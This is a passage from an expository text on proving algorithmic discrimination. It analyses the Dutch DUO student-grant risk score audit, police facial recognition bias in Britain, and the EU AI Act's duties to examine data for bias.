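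The measure is useful because it separates a real difference in risk from one the model has introduced. Sargeant and Magnusson hold the developer responsible for the second. They think a court would examine what the developer did to find and reduce such errors, though they do not expect the law to punish every one.

But Model B could satisfy conditional estimation parity by using sex as an input, which the Finnish tribunal prohibited. Meeting that condition therefore does not establish that a model is free of direct discrimination. After *Test-Achats*, an insurer may not charge men and women differently on the basis of sex, even if their risks differ, and so may have to set prices the way Model A makes predictions. A model may have to be less accurate to comply with the law on sex discrimination, unless the developer finds permitted information that accounts for the difference in risk.

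Sargeant and Magnusson build the legal prohibition into what they treat as the true process that generates defaults. They write that the tribunal considered that gender "should not be part of the true" process. They also count the whole gap between Finnish and Swedish speakers' scores as estimation error, because the tribunal saw no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups. This explains the ruling in statistical terms, but it could not have helped the tribunal to reach it, because the size of the error follows from the tribunal's conclusion. In any case, the system awarded points for language, so two people who differed only in language were bound to get different scores.

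In practice, nobody observes a borrower's true risk. A borrower either repays or defaults, and neither outcome shows whether the chance of default was 4% or 6%. A lender can estimate a large group's average risk from its repayments, but not very precisely. If 1,000 women each have a 4% chance of default, their recorded default rate will usually fall between 2.8% and 5.2%. A lender that had predicted 5% could easily not notice that it was overestimating their risk by a quarter.

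Repayment data also leave out everyone the lender turned down, such as the Finnish applicant. The estimate depends on whether the recorded outcome is the right one, as do metrics that compare predictions with labels. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that data from another country or an earlier period, or data that reflect past prejudice, can make a group look riskier than it is. A model could match such data closely, and a developer who checked it against the same data would find no error.

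## The Dutch student grant checks: an audit of indirect discrimination

From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a score to look for students who received the higher grant for living away from home but still lived with their parents. The score did not use ethnic origin, nor did it use sex or language, as the Finnish lender's score did. In 2014 DUO selected students with a family background outside Europe for checks about six times as often as other students. The national statistics office has published counts by origin for each stage of selection, so we can trace how the disparity grew as a program ranked students and staff then chose among them.

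### The score and the home visits

Students living away from home received about €2,000 a year more than those living with their parents. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, a state secretary calculated in 2011 that misuse cost the treasury tens of millions of euros a year.

The formula for the score was short. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give it as

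risk score = *e* × (*d* + *c*)

The factor *e* is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points *d* range from 5 to 120 and are higher for younger students and for those who live closer to their parents. The correction *c* adds at most 30 points for certain patterns in a student's registration records.

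With no correction, a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from her parents got 65 points for age and distance. This gave her a score of 78 at the lowest vocational levels, 72 at the higher ones, 65 in higher professional education and 52 at university. DUO treated any score of 60 or more as high risk, so she avoided that class only at university. If DUO did not know where a student's parents lived, it gave the student a score of zero and classed the risk as "unknown".

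Staff then went through each region's list in order of score and chose whom to investigate. They considered how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area, and whether the student was living with relatives. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reports that living with a brother or an aunt counted as a warning sign, although the law entitled such students to the higher grant. According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), staff did not visit student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live.

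### From court cases to population counts

In June 2023 a group of Dutch journalists published a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that 32 of the 70 lawyers approached replied. They had handled 376 court cases, and they said the student had a migration background in 367 of them (98%).

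That percentage describes the composition of the disadvantaged group only. It covers students who had hired one of these lawyers, and there is no comparable figure for the students DUO left alone. DUO did not record ethnicity or origin, so the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, could not check the figure against its files. He stopped DUO from using the score and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate.

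PwC reported on 1 March 2024. It had no data on the origin of the students DUO had checked, only migration statistics by postcode. It concluded that the system had indirectly disadvantaged students with a migration background, and that staff had contributed by doing more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. Dijkgraaf accepted that this was indirect discrimination and apologised, then repeated the apology on behalf of the whole cabinet in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

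Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO had asked to examine the checks, published better figures in May 2024 in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*. DUO supplied its records to Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only counts, rounded to the nearest ten, for 1,401 groups of students, such as those in a given risk class whom DUO had selected. The auditors could therefore calculate rates by origin without seeing any individual's origin.

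The audit covers two populations, 248,649 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014 and 50,233 who received it on 1 February 2019. The government closed the grant to new students in higher education between those dates, so most of the second population were in vocational education.

Students count as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe, while those whose grandparents migrated count as Dutch. A court would have had to connect this category to ethnic origin, because the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic origin. The Dutch government conceded discrimination without arguing the point.

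### Rates at each stage

The audit's metric for the score is equal probability of being classed as high risk, which is statistical parity under another name. Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be in a high-risk class as students of Dutch origin, and DUO selected them for a check 6.2 times as often. The published counts also allow a comparison with all other students, including those with a European migration background, and a calculation of demographic disparity (DD). For 2014 they give:

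| Outcome | Non-European background | All other students | Ratio | Non-European share of those with this outcome | Non-European share of the rest | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 28% | 14% | 2.0 | 36.0% | 19.1% | 0.17 |
| Selected for a check | 3.2% | 0.53% | 6.1 | 63.2% | 21.5% | 0.42 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.44% | 3.0 | 45.5% | 21.8% | 0.24 |
| Misuse recorded | 2.0% | 0.09% | 22 | 86.3% | 21.7% | 0.65 |

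Between the score and the selection, the ratio triples and DD more than doubles, but the difference in rates shrinks from 14 percentage points to less than 3 because DUO selected only 1.1% of all students. The selection would therefore look fairer than the score if judged by the difference alone. The negative dominance test would detect the disparity in the selection but miss the one in the score, because students with a non-European background were only 36% of the high-risk class.

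Most of the disparity in the score came from education and distance. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of all grant recipients, but 63% of those at the two lowest vocational levels and 13% of those at university. They were more than 40% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these effects, because these students were older on average and the score penalised youth. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classifies the profiling as racial discrimination and as discrimination based on socio-economic status, a ground the EU directives do not cover.

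In the 2019 scores, by contrast, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in a high-risk class. The reason is the "unknown" class of 11,260 students, about 71% of whom had a non-European background, including refugees whose parents DUO could not trace. Excluding this class raises the share with a high-risk score from 29% to 48% among students with a non-European background, and from 30% to 34% among the others.

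The UK Supreme Court's approach in *Naeem* would favour the larger pool, because a zero score is also a result of the rule. On that view, the score alone put no group at a disadvantage in 2019. But DUO still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin, so a claimant would do better to challenge the whole process.

### Students in the same risk class

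Staff might merely have followed a list that already ranked some students too high. To separate the two stages, the audit compared students within the same risk class. "Low" here covers every student with a score from 1 to 59:

| Risk class, 2014 | Students | Selected | Rate, non-European background | Rate, all other students | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42,800 | 2,400 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0.40 |
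| Low | 171,810 | 640 | 0.61% | 0.33% | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 34,050 | 140 | 0.64% | 0.27% | 0.22 |

These classes add up to 3,180 selected students, while the overall count is 2,810, perhaps because some visits never took place. The share with a non-European background is about 63% in both counts.

Even among low-risk students, staff selected those with a non-European background nearly twice as often as the others. They selected about 160 such students, compared with about 100 if the rates had been equal. This is probably because staff used information that the score did not contain. For example, a student who rented a room from an aunt 40 kilometres from home had a low score but an address that looked suspicious, while a student with the same score in a student house was exempt. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity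 in the manual selection arose.

Averaging D − A over the classes gives a conditional demographic disparity (CDD) of 0.17 if the classes are weighted by size, and 0.33 if they are weighted by the number of students selected. The results differ because the low-risk class supplies 69% of the weight in the first average but only 20% of the students selected. The drop from a DD of 0.42 to a CDD of 0.17 is therefore not enough to show that the score accounts for most of the disparity.

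A direct calculation avoids having to choose weights. If staff had selected as many students from each class as they did, but at the same rate for everyone in it, they would have chosen about 1,010 students with a non-European background. Staff choices doubled that number to 2,020.

In that imaginary case CDD would be exactly zero, but DUO would have selected 1.9% of students with a non-European background and 1.1% of the others, because a larger share of the first group had high scores. Conditioning on the risk class therefore measures only the disparity that staff added and leaves out any that came from the score. If a student challenged the whole process, the pool would be everyone with the grant, and the unconditional figure would be relevant.

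The separation is not perfect, because the high-risk class covers scores from 60 to 180 and staff started at the top. Some of the disparity within the class may come from the score, but the score can hardly explain all of it. Students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the very highest class. If staff had picked all their high-risk cases at random from that class, these students would have made up about the same share of those selected, but they made up 74%.

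### What the inspectors found

DUO recorded misuse after 1,240 of its 2,810 visits in 2014. The rate, calculated from the shares by origin, was 60% for visits to students with a non-European background and 17% for visits to other students.

The audit emphasises a different comparison, in which students with a non-European background were three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. Both comparisons are correct, but the audit divides the fruitless visits by all the students in each group, whereas the 60% and 17% are shares of the visits. The audit's comparison describes the burden on students who had done nothing wrong. The other could have helped DUO's defence, because an agency can argue that it had good reason to visit one group more if those visits uncover misuse more often.

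The argument depends on DUO's findings being right, and there is reason to doubt them. Inspectors sometimes relied on neighbours' recollections of whether they had seen a student, and DUO lost one in four of the cases that went to court. The visits also don't show how common misuse was among the students DUO never checked. DUO drew random samples in 2014 and 2017 that could have shown how common misuse was in each group, but they were too small. The audit therefore leaves open whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

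### Searching for bias without data on origin

Few auditors can get counts like these. Private companies cannot request them from Statistics Netherlands, and data protection law restricts what they may collect about ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work at Algorithm Audit, used the DUO case to test a tool that needs no data on anyone's origin. The tool looks for groups that a system treats differently.

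The tool begins with all students in one cluster and a metric for each student, here 1 for a high-risk score and 0 otherwise. It finds the cluster where the metric varies most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance from their parents. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough, and repeats the process.

Such a search can turn up chance differences, as at Berkeley, so Holstege and colleagues build the clusters from 80% of the data and test the differences on the other 20%. They use a stricter threshold because they test several clusters. In simulations without any real bias, the clusters still appeared to differ when measured on the data used to form them, but not on fresh data.

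For 2014 they left out the students with unknown risk and found three clusters among the remaining 214,599. They then estimated the share with a non-European background from the statistics office's counts for each combination of education, age and distance:

| Typical students | Number | High-risk score | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
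| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters correspond to students' origin, and Holstege and colleagues conclude that the tool can be a starting point for human experts. However, DUO's score was an easy test because the tool sorted students by the same three characteristics DUO used to calculate the score, so it largely reproduced the formula. An auditor with the formula could have seen at once that it penalised vocational students who lived near their parents. The link to origin came from the official counts, which an auditor who needs this tool would not have.

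The clusters also understate the disparity. If every student in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score, the figures in the table would imply a rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the others. The actual rates in this population were 37% and 16%. The three broad clusters capture less than half of this gap because origin and the score are also connected within each cluster. The experiment examined only the score, and finding the larger disparity in the manual selection would have required running the tool on staff decisions, preferably with data on student houses and relatives.

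### Why the justification failed

Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, but DUO could not show that its criteria served it. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that the risk factors rested on "experience and common sense", with no objective justification. DUO had reasoned, for example, that vocational students had less need to leave their parents' home. This reasoning resembles the "mere generalisations" that the Court of Justice considered insufficient in *Seymour-Smith*. A spokesperson for the minister told NL Times that people can expect a government to substantiate its criteria and that this had not happened.

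Necessity would also have been hard to prove. Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for visits at random. In a pilot in 2025 it asked a random group to send proof of where they lived, such as a tenancy agreement, and a large share sent it, according to the education ministry's progress report, *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). Such letters are less intrusive than visits and need no risk score, although it is not yet clear how much misuse they uncover.

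In a letter to parliament in November 2024, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap stated that there had been no justification for the indirect discrimination. It therefore expected courts to disregard the evidence from the home visits. The district court of Overijssel had already done so on 29 October 2024, when it ruled for a student who had appealed against DUO's decision. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that the court held the evidence to be unlawful and added that the findings of the visit would not have stood up anyway.

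That case concerned the evidence against one student. The government had already admitted the discrimination and soon abandoned its other decisions as well, so apparently no court has had to decide how large the disparity was, which pool to use or whether to condition on the score.

### Repayments and damages

The government decided in November 2024 to reverse every fine and repayment order resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 current and former students will get money back, at an expected cost of €61 million, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*. DUO made the first repayments in September 2025, starting with the simplest files, and the ministry expects to complete the reviews in 2028.

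In *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 2 April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state is also liable for damages. The state will offer €500 each to about 12,000 people whom DUO visited but did not penalise, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 whom it penalised. People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. Up to 4,000 more, whom DUO visited during trials from 2009 to 2012, have to come forward themselves. The ministry has set aside €80 million, about half of it for administration. It aimed to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

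Students can be paid whether or not they belong to the protected group. More than a third of the students DUO selected in 2014 did not have a non-European background, and they qualify on the same terms. Students who did live with their parents also qualify, because the state assumes that all the decisions relied on unlawful evidence. The standard offer is therefore made without examining individual causation, which *Essop* allows employers to dispute, though a student's own conduct can still count in an individual assessment.

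DUO is preparing a new risk-based selection model meant to be effective without discriminating. The ministry's progress report identifies a lack of clean, reliable data on past checks as an obstacle. In the 2014 data, for example, DUO recorded misuse for 2.0% of all students with a non-European background and 0.09% of the others, so a model trained on those records would be fitted to data in which misuse was 22 times as common in the first group. Much of that ratio comes from whom DUO chose to visit. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch commission on discrimination has since advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

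## Police facial recognition in Britain: proportions without a known pool

The Dutch auditors could calculate rates by origin because Statistics Netherlands held data on every student, including those DUO did not check. South Wales Police had no comparable data when it tested live facial recognition, because its system deleted the data of everyone who did not match a face on its watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the trial. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had breached the Equality Act, although nobody had shown that the software was biased.

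### The trial in South Wales

The force used the system at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Cameras on vans or poles filmed passers-by. Software called NeoFace Watch converted each face into measurements and compared them with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist, including suspects, people wanted on warrants and missing people. It gave each pair of faces a similarity score and raised an alert if the score passed a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who are not on it.

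An officer then compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person. On 21 December 2017, when Bridges says he walked past the van in a Cardiff shopping street, the system raised ten alerts. Two were false, and the police took no action on one of those.

### A duty to inquire

Bridges relied on section 149 of the *Equality Act*, the public sector equality duty, and did not claim indirect discrimination under section 19. The duty requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It began in 2000 as a race equality duty, after an inquiry found institutional racism in the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager.

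A claimant under section 19 has to show that a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and that the claimant shares that disadvantage. Under section 149, the claimant has to show only that the authority did not give proper thought to the possible effects of its actions. An authority that lacks the information it needs has to take reasonable steps to get it.

The duty concerns the process, so an authority that has rigorously investigated the effects can decide for itself how much weight to give them. But meeting the duty would not defeat a section 19 claim if the rule harmed one group more and the authority could not justify it.

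The High Court had dismissed Bridges's argument as having "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence of bias in the software. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the public sector equality duty is meant to stop an authority from accidentally overlooking such information.

The manufacturer's witness said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without those details. The judges did not decide between the two experts. They held that the manufacturer's wish for confidentiality might be understandable but did not excuse the police from a duty they could not delegate. They also held that having an officer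 check each alert was not enough, because people too make mistakes when they identify strangers.

The force had therefore "not done all that they reasonably could" to meet the duty. The judges also found a breach of the right to private life, because the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

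*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats *Bridges* as a case about who must test a government algorithm, the government or the person affected. Section 149 puts that burden on the government. This helps people who, like Galina Meister, suspect discrimination but have no access to the other side's records. It helps them only when they are dealing with a public authority, because an ordinary private employer has no equivalent duty.

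### Alerts without a crowd

The police did offer some statistics. Dominic Edgell, a constable, had reviewed the alerts from about a year of the trial:

| | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 188 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 102 | 82% |
| Total | 82 | 208 | 290 | 72% |

The figures do not support Edgell's conclusion that he had seen no bias based on sex or ethnicity. They also do not support the claim that an alert about a woman was considerably more likely to be wrong.

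What matters to a passer-by who is not on the watchlist is the chance of setting off a false alert. To calculate it, one divides the false alerts for each sex by the number of men or women scanned who were not on the list. The police had deleted the data that might have supplied those numbers. Suppose that the cameras scanned 50,000 such people. The table applies Edgell's real counts of false alerts to three invented crowds:

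| Women scanned | Men scanned | False alerts per 1,000 women | False alerts per 1,000 men | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 2.71 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.68 |

The first crowd has practically no disparity between men and women. In the second, which might be a football crowd, a woman is 2.7 times as likely as a man to set off a false alert, while in the third, a man is more likely to set one off.

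The total number of people scanned does not affect the ratio. If *D* is women's share of the false alerts and *p* is their share of the people scanned, then

ratio of women's rate to men's = [*D* / (1 − *D*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Women set off 84 of the 208 false alerts, or 40.4%, so the false alert rates for women and men are equal only if women were 40.4% of the crowd, and their share is unknown. Demographic disparity cannot be calculated either, because the police deleted the data of the people who had the good outcome.

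The shares of 66% and 82% do not solve the problem, because they also depend on how many wanted people walked past. In the first crowd, men and women who are not on the list have almost the same risk of a false alert, but alerts for women are wrong more often because the cameras found 64 wanted men and only 18 wanted women.

Edgell's figures on ethnicity are even harder to interpret. He classed 98.5% of the people falsely flagged as "white north European", which leaves about three people from all other groups. If those groups were 5% of the crowd, equal false alert rates would have produced about ten false alerts for them, so the system would seem to have favoured them. If they were 0.5%, equal rates would have produced one, so it would seem to have disadvantaged them.

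The watchlist also affects who is falsely flagged, because software tends to confuse people who look alike. A list of mostly white men will produce false alerts mostly about white men, whatever the software's weaknesses. Edgell noted that a number of the false alerts about women came mainly from two people on the list, whose features were so generic that many passers-by resembled them.

The force's barrister argued that it could not have the missing figures because it deleted the data to protect privacy. The Court of Appeal accepted this but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing. An observer could have estimated the number of men and women in a crowd without keeping anyone's picture, though guessing ethnicity by eye is less reliable. The other option is to test the software on volunteers, whose sex and ethnicity are known.

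### The laboratory tests of 2025

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, ran such a test on a different police system, which officers use to search the Police National Database for a face, such as one from security camera footage. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make about 25,000 searches a month among some 19 million custody photographs.

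For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published that December, the laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody pictures, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often such a search returned at least one picture above the threshold. The last column shows how often the system found the right person when that person was in the database:

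| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men | Right person found (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was nearly 140 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is very imprecise, because the white rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as one would expect if the system had falsely matched only one white volunteer. At 0.70 the ratio falls to 4.4, but the difference between the two rates rises from about 5 percentage points to 39. By the ratio alone, the lower threshold would seem better, even though half the searches for Black people outside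 the database return a false match at that threshold.

The figure for all Black volunteers also combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, which is well below the 5.3% for Asian men.

The Home Office acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the system was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups. It did not give the threshold the police used, but it reported that at that threshold the system found the right person in over 99% of searches. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate rules out 0.85 and 0.90, the thresholds with few or no false matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

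The laboratory counted a system as equitable if differences between groups were not statistically significant, and it judged that the system met this standard at 0.85. Yet 1.2% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with none for Black men or white people. A difference that is not significant in a test with 401 volunteers can still affect people when the system runs 25,000 searches a month.

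### Who is in the pool?

The rates in the table describe the unknown people in security footage whom the police were searching for. A false match does them no direct harm, but it may harm the person whose custody picture the system returns, who could become a suspect. If that person brought a claim, the pool under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Naeem* would be everyone with a picture in the database.

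The chance that a search wrongly returns a given person's picture depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top matches and white men 4%. The National Physical Laboratory then weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, keeping the software and threshold the same. Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. Since each group supplied about a sixth of the pictures, the system wrongly returned Black women about nine times as often as white men with equal searches, and white men about three times as often as Black women with weighted searches.

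This does not make the software fair, since Asian men were about 7% of the searches in the second case but 27% of the false top matches. But it does mean that nobody can work out the disadvantage to people in the real database from the laboratory's error rates without knowing who is in the database and whom the police search for. A database built from arrests is unlikely to hold six equal groups, since white men were 69% of those arrested in the figures the laboratory used.

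### Errors and outcomes

Outcomes can be unequal even when error rates are equal. In the invented crowd of 20,000 women and 30,000 men, passers-by of both sexes have the same risk of a false alert, but the cameras flag 0.63% of the men and 0.51% of the women, counting both true and false alerts. This gap would breach statistical parity but not equalised odds, which compares error rates.

A court would probably not count the true alerts towards a particular disadvantage. Section 23 of the *Equality Act* requires the people compared to be in materially similar circumstances, and someone wanted on a warrant is in a different position from a passer-by. If the police chose the names on the watchlist unfairly, the rule to challenge would be how they chose them.

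Being stopped by mistake is a disadvantage in the ordinary sense. The most useful figure for a claimant would be the proportion of people in each group whom the police stopped even though they were not on the list. The software's error rate differs from this figure because an officer may dismiss a false alert before approaching anyone. A large gap in error rates would be good evidence for a prima facie case, but officers' decisions can narrow or widen the gap, and the laboratory did not test those decisions.

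At a threshold of 0.90, the database system also missed matches, failing to return the right picture in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. Suspects have little reason to complain about these errors, but missing people might, and the Home Office counts finding missing people among the system's uses.

### After the tests

The Home Office responded in December 2025 that officers always check potential matches and look for further evidence. It bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on the results (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful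 Arrests*, 2026, relaying a Guardian report). These findings support the doubts expressed in *Bridges* about human checks.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before the Home Office published the tests. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

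A court considered live facial recognition again in 2026, under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than equality law. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after its system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo argued that the force's policy breached the Convention because it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

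Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges' remark that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The remark describes how the claimants framed their case and is not a finding that the system treats ethnic groups equally. One false match between brothers would have shown little about error rates. LBC reported that both claimants intended to challenge the ruling.

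On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) sets out plans to require independent tests of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race, and to let a new watchdog seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office also described its new algorithm for database searches, which forces can adopt from 2027, as "without bias". An earlier Home Office *Summary* (2025) found only that the algorithm has settings at which differences between groups are not statistically significant. Police forces will still have to choose one of those settings and, under section 149, keep checking its effects in use.

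## The EU AI Act: a duty to look for bias

A British public authority has to find out whether its software might discriminate, but an ordinary private employer does not. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) introduces a duty to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it. The duty also covers private companies, including those that sell hiring software.

The Act applies directly in every member state and sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and scoring people's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. An employer who uses the system is called a deployer and has fewer duties.

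### What providers have to examine

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes this obligation to evaluate datasets as new.

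Article 10 refers to prohibited discrimination, which links it to the equality directives and their gaps. For example, the directives do not cover age discrimination in lending. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists age as a prohibited ground of discrimination, so the provider of a credit score could not safely ignore age.

Several other articles affect group outcomes:

- **Accuracy:** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. This does not ensure equal outcomes if the provider measures accuracy against biased past decisions.
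- **Information:** Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups.
- **Human oversight:** Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system and be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Overriding it can also widen a disparity, as the staff at DUO did.
- **Monitoring:** Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after they have sold it.

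None of these articles specifies a fairness metric or sets a threshold. A provider could choose equal outcome rates, equal error rates or conditional demographic disparity (CDD), and might prefer whichever makes its product look best. But it must record the choice, because Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

### The postponement to December 2027

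The rules for hiring systems and the other uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were not ready on time.

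Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Discrimination law applies to all these systems, including while they are exempt from the Act's requirements.

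The articles on monitoring and on explaining decisions are in a chapter that has applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the articles probably have little effect on hiring before then.

Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. This is largely true of the bias rules, because the duty to examine data for bias is unchanged and the Act still sets no metric for it.

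### Standards that might supply a metric

Harmonised standards could fill this gap. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

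The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The others, including the one on bias, were still in development that month, so no harmonised standard yet specifies which fairness metric providers should use or what value is acceptable.

If a later standard sets a threshold, standards committees will have made a choice that Wachter and colleagues wanted to leave to courts and regulators. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency about how the organisations develop these standards. Conforming to such a standard would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only, and would not bind a court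 deciding whether an employer breached the equality directives.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Comparing outcomes across ethnic groups requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are much easier to use for testing.

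The original Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The legislators reasoned that bias can also result from what deployers do, and can arise in other systems, such as a tool that assesses applications for permits. The permission is already available, unlike the duties in Article 10, which do not apply yet.

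The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the use of sensitive data to be clearly limited in scope and subject to a test of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. The final text of the EU's amending regulation allows such use only where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for detecting and correcting bias. Whoever uses the sensitive data must secure them, not let other parties access them, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

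These safeguards protect applicants' privacy but may make claims harder to prove. An employer might not be able to give an outside auditor the ethnicity of individual applicants. By the time a rejected applicant sues, the employer may have deleted the data and kept only totals, which cannot be recalculated for a different pool.

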